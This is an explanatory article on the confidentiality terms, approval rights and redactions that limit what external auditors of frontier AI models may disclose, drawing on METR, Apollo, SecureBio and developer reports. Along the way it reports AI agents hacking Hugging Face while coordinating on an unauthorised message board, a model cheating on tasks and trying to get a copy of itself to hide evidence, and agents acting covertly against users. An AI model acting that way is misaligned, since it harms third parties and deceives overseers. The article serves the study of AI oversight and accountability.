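# What Auditors of Frontier AI Models May and Must Disclose: Confidentiality, Privilege and Reporting Duties

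## What do auditors of frontier models find, and who might need to know?

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable at the time it is made. Its developer is the company that trains it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Before releasing a model, developers often let outsiders test it for ways it could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or trying to evade human control. These outsiders are auditors in the broad sense, which covers any person or organization outside the developer that assesses a model or the company behind it. Most auditors who see a model before its release first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from revealing specified information without permission.

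An auditor who finds something alarming holds information that the developer largely controls and that other people may have good reason to want. Whom the auditor may tell depends on the contract, reporting statutes, whistleblower law, professional custom and the kind of finding.

### Who the auditors are and what they see

Some auditors are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR runs on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free model access that they provide. Other auditors are businesses, such as the consulting firm Accenture, which will evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic announced this work in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such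 work over five years. Governments also have their own institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Auditors specialise in different risks. In a comparison of developers' testing arrangements, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed SecureBio for biological risks, Pattern Labs for cyberattacks, METR for sabotage and the automation of AI research, and Apollo Research for covert and deceptive behaviour.

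Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model the developer was about to release. They also had little time. According to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had a checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for seven days and worked on GPT-5 for three weeks. UK AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days or more as the appropriate period for most serious risks. Testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said testing windows had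 shrunk from weeks to days.

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sends prompts to the model over the internet and reads the answers. Some auditors get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biology and cybersecurity testers versions of a model with and without its safety measures, so that they could see what it was able to do without them. Other testers could read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. OpenAI has also asked outsiders to review its own experiments instead of running new ones, where the experiments needed equipment that few organisations outside the large developers have.

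In autumn 2026 developers began to let auditors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. A month later OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of access vary a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Still, an auditor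 inside the company can learn about the company as well as the model, which widens the range of possible findings and means that more of what the auditor knows is confidential.

Auditors who test a model after its release, without the developer's help, mostly avoid the problem. Gray Swan, a company that runs its own tests on each new public model, publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. Three had no company involvement, and all three were of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The drawback is that the public already has the model by the time the auditor learns what it can do.

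### Evaluation and audit

METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in 2023, and many people in AI safety came to believe that it had standing access to new models before release. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, called that belief incorrect. METR then said publicly that nobody should regard it as having audited either model. It described the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, and said it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation because it could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never saw the version that OpenAI released. It added that nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to release, and that it had worked under an NDA, with neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

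The last reason is that an audit differs from an evaluation. An evaluation measures something, such as how well a model answers questions in virology. An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a standard, and people outside the company rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for rigorous verification with deep access to non-public information. An evaluator can do excellent work without owing outsiders anything. By these definitions, most outside work on frontier models up to 2025 was evaluation. METR's later work comes closer to auditing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a range of internal information, and none of them had the right to approve the resulting publication. Even so, METR wrote that it had not designed the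 exercise to provide "robust accountability". The broad sense of "auditor" is convenient, but it should not suggest the powers or duties of a financial auditor.

### Four kinds of finding

A finding is any conclusion an auditor reaches about a model's capabilities, its behaviour or the developer's safeguards. Findings about frontier models fall into four kinds, and different rules apply to each.

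The first is a dangerous capability, meaning that the model could materially help someone cause severe harm, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of such evidence. With OpenAI's biological filters off, the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from that score, so it measures what the model knows, not what an ordinary user can get from it. A high score also doesn't prove danger by itself, because someone still has to judge whether the knowledge would bring a real person closer to causing harm, and experts can disagree about that. SecureBio saw no distinct step up in biological capability over earlier models.

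In the same assessment, SecureBio found a separate problem, a flaw in the model's safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also screens conversations with separate programs called classifiers. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request on one of SecureBio's hazardous-biology tests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused them all. Versions with the full set of safeguards had always refused every request, so the flaw was in the model's own refusals. SecureBio still considered that layer important because users may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. A developer can often repair a flaw like this in days, but the repair doesn't remove the model's underlying capability.

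Incidents have already happened, and they have a date and often a victim, so they are easier to write into a reporting law than capabilities are. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. The Decoder reported that METR has since asked developers to log all such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

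The fourth kind of finding is that the developer has not followed its own published safety framework, which names the dangerous capabilities it watches for and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. Such failures can be invisible from outside the company. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to the models. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging. An auditor who only sent prompts to the public model could not have discovered this.

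Whether such a lapse breaks a published commitment depends on how the developer worded the commitment, and is open to argument. A finding that criticizes a developer's reasoning can also matter, even if the developer has broken no rule or commitment. For example, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

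### Who could use a finding

Developers can reasonably argue for keeping some findings confidential. Anthropic argues that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. But there are other options between secrecy and publication. At least six groups could act on a finding, and they need different amounts of detail.

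| Recipient | What it could do | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Reproduce the result, repair the safeguard, propose a delay | Everything, including the prompts and the model's answers |
| The developer's board | Overrule management on the release, ask why staff did not follow the framework | The conclusion, its severity and any disagreement about it |
| A regulator | Ask for documents, investigate, enforce the law where it has the power, warn other agencies | The conclusion and enough evidence to test it |
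| Other developers | Check their own models for the same capability or weakness | The method of testing, but seldom the harmful output |
| Affected third parties | Close a breach, protect their users, seek compensation | The facts that concern them |
| The public | Decide whether to use the product, press the company or lawmakers | The conclusion, without the dangerous detail |

The developer's staff need to know about nearly every finding first, because only they can change the model before its release. Telling only them is not enough when the finding is about the company's own conduct. A third party such as Hugging Face has an obvious claim to know about an incident in its own systems. It is less obvious which outsiders need to know about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, because there is no identifiable victim yet. Telling the public is difficult because it also informs the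 few people who would like to misuse the model.

### Permission and duty

Someone has permission to disclose a finding if passing it on breaks no contract or law, and a duty to disclose it if staying silent would break one. In the 2023 pilots, METR had neither. By October 2026 it had gained some permissions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research secured a similar right from OpenAI, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. These permissions do not oblige either auditor to warn anybody.

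An auditor who is permitted but not required to disclose may still choose to keep quiet, and has a motive to. Developers grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that the need for good relations with companies had affected how readily it objected to redactions. An auditor under a legal duty can at least tell the developer that the auditor has no choice. A duty may also allow disclosures that a contract would otherwise forbid, since confidentiality terms, including OpenAI's published ones, can make an exception for disclosures that the law requires.

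Statutes on frontier AI mostly place reporting duties on the developer. A developer may therefore have to tell a regulator about facts that its auditor discovered and must keep secret. If the developer fails to report, its duty does not pass automatically to the auditor, who knows that a report is due but may not have permission to make it.

### An invented case

Suppose a small non-profit auditor in California signs a contract, including an NDA, to test an unreleased model. The developer, a large company also in California, sells its models across the United States and in the European Union. The auditor's biologists find that the model gives people without expert training serious help towards making a biological weapon, and they tell the developer's safety staff. The biologists then learn that the company plans to release the model in two weeks, with safeguards they think a determined user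 could get around. The safety staff accept the finding about the model's capability but think the safeguards are good enough, and the company keeps its release date.

The auditor has an undisputed finding of a dangerous capability and a finding about safeguards that the developer disputes. No incident has occurred. Suppose also that the developer's published framework promises "adequate" safeguards for any model with this capability. The auditor may then believe that the release would break that promise, while the developer believes it would not. Of the six possible recipients, only the developer's staff definitely know about the findings. The board may not have heard about them, and no regulator, rival company or member of the public has.

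The timing in the invented case is realistic, even generous. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, reported preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. The developer made the change that SecureBio's finding called for. In the invented case the developer does not make the change, so the auditor has to work out whom else it may or must tell.

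## What do auditors agree to keep secret?

Auditors' contracts with developers are seldom public. The most detailed view of them comes from OpenAI, which attached what it calls "illustrative" excerpts from its agreements with outside testers to its November 2025 post on external testing. Two of the three excerpts use "Supplier" for the tester, while the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so they probably come from at least two agreements. An auditor who signed one may not have agreed to the terms of another. The full contracts are not public and may contain exceptions that the excerpts leave out.

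### OpenAI's published clauses

Under the Supplier agreement, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the auditor receives or gains access to while doing the work. It also includes the auditor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The auditor must hold all of this "in strict confidence", use it only to perform the services, and not disclose it "to others". Nothing in the excerpt requires OpenAI to label information as confidential first.

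NDAs typically protect information that one side gives the other. This one also covers work product, which includes what the auditor works out alone. If an auditor's biologist writes a memo concluding that a model could help a novice make a toxin, the memo is confidential even if OpenAI supplied none of the reasoning. The NDA's terms are confidential too, so the auditor needs OpenAI's agreement before it can show readers how much freedom it had in writing its report.

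Under the Supplier agreement, information is not confidential if it becomes public through no fault of the auditor, if the auditor can show that it already had the information, or if a third party with the right to share it passes it on. The Researcher agreement also exempts information that the auditor's staff develop independently, provided that those people never had access to OpenAI's information. Such exceptions are standard in commercial NDAs, but they rarely help someone testing an unreleased model, who usually learns about it only through that work.

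A separate clause lets the auditor use its work product for research, education and academic publication, on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and the auditor must submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The words "or disclosure" seem to cover private briefings as well as published papers. The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond and doesn't list acceptable grounds for refusal. It also allows for agreements in which OpenAI "licenses back" the work product to the auditor, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns it.

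Unreleased models get the strictest treatment. OpenAI defines a non-public model as any model, version or snapshot that it has not released to the general public by the auditor's proposed publication date. Such a model's outputs are confidential, as is any work product the auditor created or discovered by using it. An auditor who wants to warn people before a release therefore needs permission.

Waiting for the release may not help, because the developer may never release the version that the auditor tested. In its 2023 pilot, METR never saw the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. Auditors also test versions with fewer safeguards, which the developer has good reason never to release. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. Read literally, the Supplier wording would keep results from such a version confidential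 however long the ordinary model had been on sale.

The Researcher agreement allows more disclosure. It exempts noncommercial research from the confidentiality duty if OpenAI has approved it in writing or if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The duty also ends two years after each piece of information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which must stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets.

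Two years is far too long to delay a warning about a new model, given how quickly newer ones follow. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the later GPT-5.6 Sol only seven months apart. How much the trade-secret exception adds depends on the finding. In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method easily fits that definition, but a bare conclusion that a model is dangerous fits less well because the main benefit of hiding it is avoiding bad publicity. A developer could still argue that such a conclusion qualifies.

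Finally, the Researcher agreement permits disclosures "required by law or court order", so an auditor can answer a subpoena. The auditor must try to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. But the excerpts OpenAI published contain no express exception for an auditor who reports a danger to a regulator without being compelled to. A regulator with the right powers could demand the finding, but it may not know the finding exists, and the auditor may not be free to report it.

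### Approval and notice

A developer with an approval right can stop or change what an auditor publishes, while one with a right to notice can only read the draft in advance and comment on it.

METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. It included the same note in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that OpenAI's review had not affected the GPT-5 report's conclusions or tone.

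According to a footnote in the June 2026 note, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about risk. However, the contract gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR could freely publish anything that relied only on information that was public by then. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

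OpenAI seems to have respected the understanding. It approved a report in which METR said it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR also described incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. But METR's overall conclusions about risk in these reports were reassuring, so the published record doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a finding that threatened a release. If a developer blocked a whole report, outsiders would probably not hear of it.

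Confidentiality also limits what readers can check in a published report. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities. METR published summaries of most of these assurances and said it had not independently verified them. It could not explain the assumptions behind its forecast of future capabilities beyond saying that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

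For its Frontier Risk Report, METR agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that it would give them notice before publishing the public report but would not need their approval. It first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could release. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

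Any of the companies could also make a silent exit, withdrawing without the public learning of it, at any time before it approved the release of its information. METR itself chose to leave out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's terms also comes from METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts of its risk report both with and without redactions. An auditor with both versions can see what the redactions hide from the public, but that access does not itself permit disclosure.

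METR now has principles for this kind of work, titled "Our approach to working with AI companies". According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, they cover projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. METR's policy is also to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. These are METR's own commitments, and a developer accepts them only if it signs a contract that reflects them.

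The industry has not settled on common terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, described its members' practices for outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum expects assessors to "maintain confidentiality agreements" and advises giving them only the minimum information necessary. The report leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work. It has no rule on whether a developer may veto publication or what an assessor should do about a danger that the developer will not address.

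### Secrecy inside the auditor

Auditors also restrict information among their own staff. METR sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and begins the names of documents and chat channels with the level. Information about an unreleased model is at the most restricted end. Only the researchers working on the evaluation can see the model's answers, and only they may know what it can do, when it is being tested or which company made it. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its maker the "playful-panda lab" even when talking to someone who also knows which company it is.

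METR's staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive names in calendar events, which show up on the displays outside meeting rooms, and betting on public prediction markets about matters METR may have inside knowledge of. Staff should also avoid confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since that narrows down what it does have. They may not comment on a developer based on non-public information.

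These rules make it safer for a developer to hand over an unreleased model. They also leave a researcher who finds something alarming with few colleagues who know enough to discuss whether to keep quiet about it. METR's public description of the policy focuses on preventing leaks and includes no procedure for deciding when to warn an outsider.

An auditor may have its own reasons for secrecy, apart from any contract. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that some of its research could be risky in the wrong hands. New projects therefore start at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change. Apollo also refuses work that would lead to its results being misrepresented. That could give it grounds to decline or withdraw from a contract, but it doesn't give Apollo permission to publish.

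### Do the developers' reasons justify the clauses?

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality, intellectual property and factual accuracy, and it attaches strict security conditions to sensitive access. These concerns are reasonable, and METR agrees that developers should be able to share technical details without those details spreading. But the published clauses cover more than these concerns.

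Trade secrets are the easiest case. A developer that explains its training methods to an auditor needs assurance that competitors will not learn them. A confidentiality clause limited to those methods and other specified technical information would provide that assurance, without needing to cover every conclusion the auditor reaches or the terms of the contract. For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies controlled whether their own information was released, but they did not control the report itself.

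Security justifies more secrecy. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards can help an attacker, and so can a detailed account of how the safeguards work, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. The prompts and harmful answers from a biological test may need to stay secret permanently. There is less reason to withhold the overall conclusion, especially from a government agency that can store secrets. Yet OpenAI's clauses, as published, treat a one-sentence warning to an agency the same as dangerous instructions posted online.

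Accuracy is a real problem because evaluation results can depend heavily on the auditor's choices. METR tried to estimate the longest software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust. A developer that reads a draft may catch an error or explain an odd result, but it needs only notice and a chance to reply to do so, as the one-week draft in the Frontier Risk Report showed.

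Developers could answer that broad terms make access possible. A company's lawyers can't easily predict what an auditor will learn, so they may prefer to cover everything and grant permission later. Narrower clauses might lead the company to share less. METR called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and supported trying out methods without the friction of formal oversight. But the Frontier Risk Report gave METR both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier projects had. That is one exercise with four willing companies, all of which could leave silently, but it shows that a developer can give deep access without demanding a veto.

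### When courts refuse to enforce an NDA

A court may refuse to enforce parts of a signed NDA. American courts often use a test from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under this test, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. So in a close case, the court enforces the term. Judges look for such policies mainly in statutes and earlier decisions. They consider how strong the policy is, how serious any misconduct was and what the parties were entitled to expect.

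Hiding a crime is the standard example of a purpose that courts will not support. *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972), a federal appeals case, resembles an auditor's situation quite closely. The operators of an Oklahoma oil well hired a firm to survey it, and the firm promised to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under neighbouring land, and the firm told people with an interest in that land. The operators sued for breach of contract and lost, because public policy favours the disclosure of crime. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), a California appeals court likewise refused to enforce a settlement that barred a customer from reporting a securities agent's misconduct to the industry's regulator.

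A dangerous capability is different, because building or selling a model that has one is not in itself a crime in the United States. A judge would have to decide whether the danger was grave enough to override the auditor's promise of confidentiality, based on technical evidence that experts may dispute. The auditor could argue that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, shows that the state has a policy of bringing such dangers to light. The developer could reply that the legislature chose which reports to require and whom to protect, and that the court should not extend either. The auditor may have a stronger case for disclosing that a developer has broken its own safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

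English courts have gone further in protecting disclosures about dangers that break no law. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish a manufacturer's confidential documents, which cast doubt on the accuracy of its breath-testing device, which police used on drivers. The judges did not require proof that the manufacturer had done anything wrong, because unreliable readings could lead to wrongful convictions. A California court does not have to follow that decision.

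The outcome also depends on how much the auditor discloses and to whom. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against an employee who had copied a huge number of company files while preparing a fraud claim, partly because she had taken far more than she could justify. A short, private warning to an agency with jurisdiction would be easier to defend than publishing a full report. But an auditor learns whether the defence works only after the developer has sued, and a small non-profit may be unable to afford the case. Some statutes protect particular disclosures regardless of the NDA, and relying on them is much safer where they apply.

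### The invented case

Suppose the NDA in the invented case uses the wording of OpenAI's Supplier excerpts. Both of the auditor's findings are then confidential, including its biologists' own reasoning, and it needs written approval to publish them. Results from any version that the company keeps private will stay confidential after the release in two weeks. The auditor can discuss the findings with the developer's staff, and probably with its board, which is part of the company that signed the contract and so is hard to describe as "others" (though the full contract might name a single point of contact). It can also ask for written permission to tell a regulator, and nothing in the excerpts penalises asking. If the company refuses or doesn't reply, the excerpts give the auditor no right to warn the regulator unprompted. It could do so anyway and argue public policy in court, but it could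 not count on winning, because the capability is lawful and the company disputes that its safeguards are inadequate.

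## What have developers removed from audit reports before publication?

Redaction is the removal of information from a report before publishing it or passing it on. A right to redact is weaker than the approval right in OpenAI's published clauses, because the auditor can still publish something. But a developer that removes enough evidence can leave readers with a conclusion they cannot check. Most of what outsiders know about redaction in practice comes from METR, whose reports usually record what the developer removed. In one case the developer removed five passages, and in another, most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusion.

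### Redactions in Anthropic's own reports

Sometimes the developer writes the report and the auditor only reviews it. Anthropic publishes sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it removed from the public version.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judges those redactions by their general scope, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

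Anthropic attributed four redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR mostly agreed, but it thought one of the four passages was commercially sensitive without containing intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth. METR thought that publishing any of the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

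This check is useful because readers can't tell whether a developer's stated reason for a gap in its report is genuine. But METR judged only the five marked redactions. Anthropic had also told METR things privately that were never in the report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included them. At least one was important. The report cited results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse on the test than the report indicated. METR published this, and added that it now thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

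METR also dropped some criticisms after Anthropic shared private information. It had originally objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic then shared some information about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection. The review marks where this happened but doesn't include the information that satisfied METR. METR said of its first such review, in 2025, that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

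A developer can also change its report after the auditor has finished. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report and expected the final public text to resemble the second. METR (2026) promised to publish an updated review if the final text contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, readers may think the auditor endorses a text it has never read.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic despite having seen confidential material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public information and found the company's February 2026 reasoning inadequate.

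### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Because METR wrote the report itself, each company could withhold its own non-public facts but not METR's conclusions. A company could also have METR anonymise a fact, so that readers learned what had happened but not at which company.

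METR's published report still contained plenty of material unflattering to the companies. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to hide what they had done.

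The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which the auditor says whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. METR wrote that they had not, except where the report noted otherwise. In a footnote, METR explained that it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mark where.

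METR needed good relations with the companies, which had made it slower to contest redactions and was one reason it offered them a silent exit. METR decided which redactions to contest and which to mention, and the same relationships could have influenced both decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing public contradicts them. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement about the importance of details they can't see.

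Because companies could withdraw without public disclosure, readers can't know whether another company began the exercise, disliked its private report and left. Companies might not have taken part without this option, and the four named companies stayed to the end.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to keep agents isolated from each other. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

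On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents of this kind. The next day it agreed on terms with OpenAI for investigating this one. The terms fell well short of the full investigation described in the proposal, as summarized by The Decoder.

| What METR proposed in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either; access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part |
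| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, covering the vast majority of the agents involved |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for causes | None, because the agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

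METR had acknowledged in July that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August exercise is closer to that. METR took no fee, but its team of three used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to run OpenAI's models. Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the team needed the credits to have AI agents do much of the analysis. The team warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

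OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and eventually gave them a set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on compromising the company's own systems after July 13, but both matters were out of scope. The scope also excluded whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and the quality of its own investigation.

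The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

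A paraphrase conveys the gist of an excerpt but not its exact wording, which matters when judging what an agent was trying to do. The investigators marked some phrases whose meaning they were unsure of, but readers can't check the original words for themselves. The investigators also edited the draft in response to OpenAI's comments on its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the published text doesn't show where.

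Critics argued that nobody should call this an independent investigation, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information it liked and could decline to invite METR after the next incident. They also thought the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow, and they disliked the team's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which that model had taken part. One critic compared the arrangement with the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which can subpoena evidence, choose its own questions and investigate the next crash without an airline's goodwill. This critic wanted legislation to make AI companies submit to investigation after a sufficiently serious incident.

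The investigators conceded part of this in their report. They said that worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. But they stood by their findings. They described OpenAI as very forthcoming, noting that it had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the limits on how fast they could use its models, and they thought this set a strong precedent.

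That is a good defence of the findings, which the critics mostly did not dispute, but a weaker one of the terms. The disagreement depends largely on what OpenAI would have done if METR had insisted on more. If OpenAI would have agreed, the investigators settled for too little, but if it would have refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. Nobody outside the negotiations can be sure, but OpenAI tripled the length of the visit and supplied about four times as many transcripts when the investigators identified gaps, which suggests that they could have asked for somewhat more.

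The report does not seem to have ended METR's access to OpenAI, which later named METR as one of its first embedded assessors. METR's *Updates* also lists an October 2026 report on OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee describe several new vulnerabilities they found in three weeks of testing.

### The autumn assessments of Anthropic

In its next large exercise, at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about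 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it said Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

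Anthropic's reason is plausible, since its rivals would want to know how it is speeding up its research. Keeping that information from them may also make people safer if AI is already advancing dangerously fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so a reader can't infer from them which motive mattered more.

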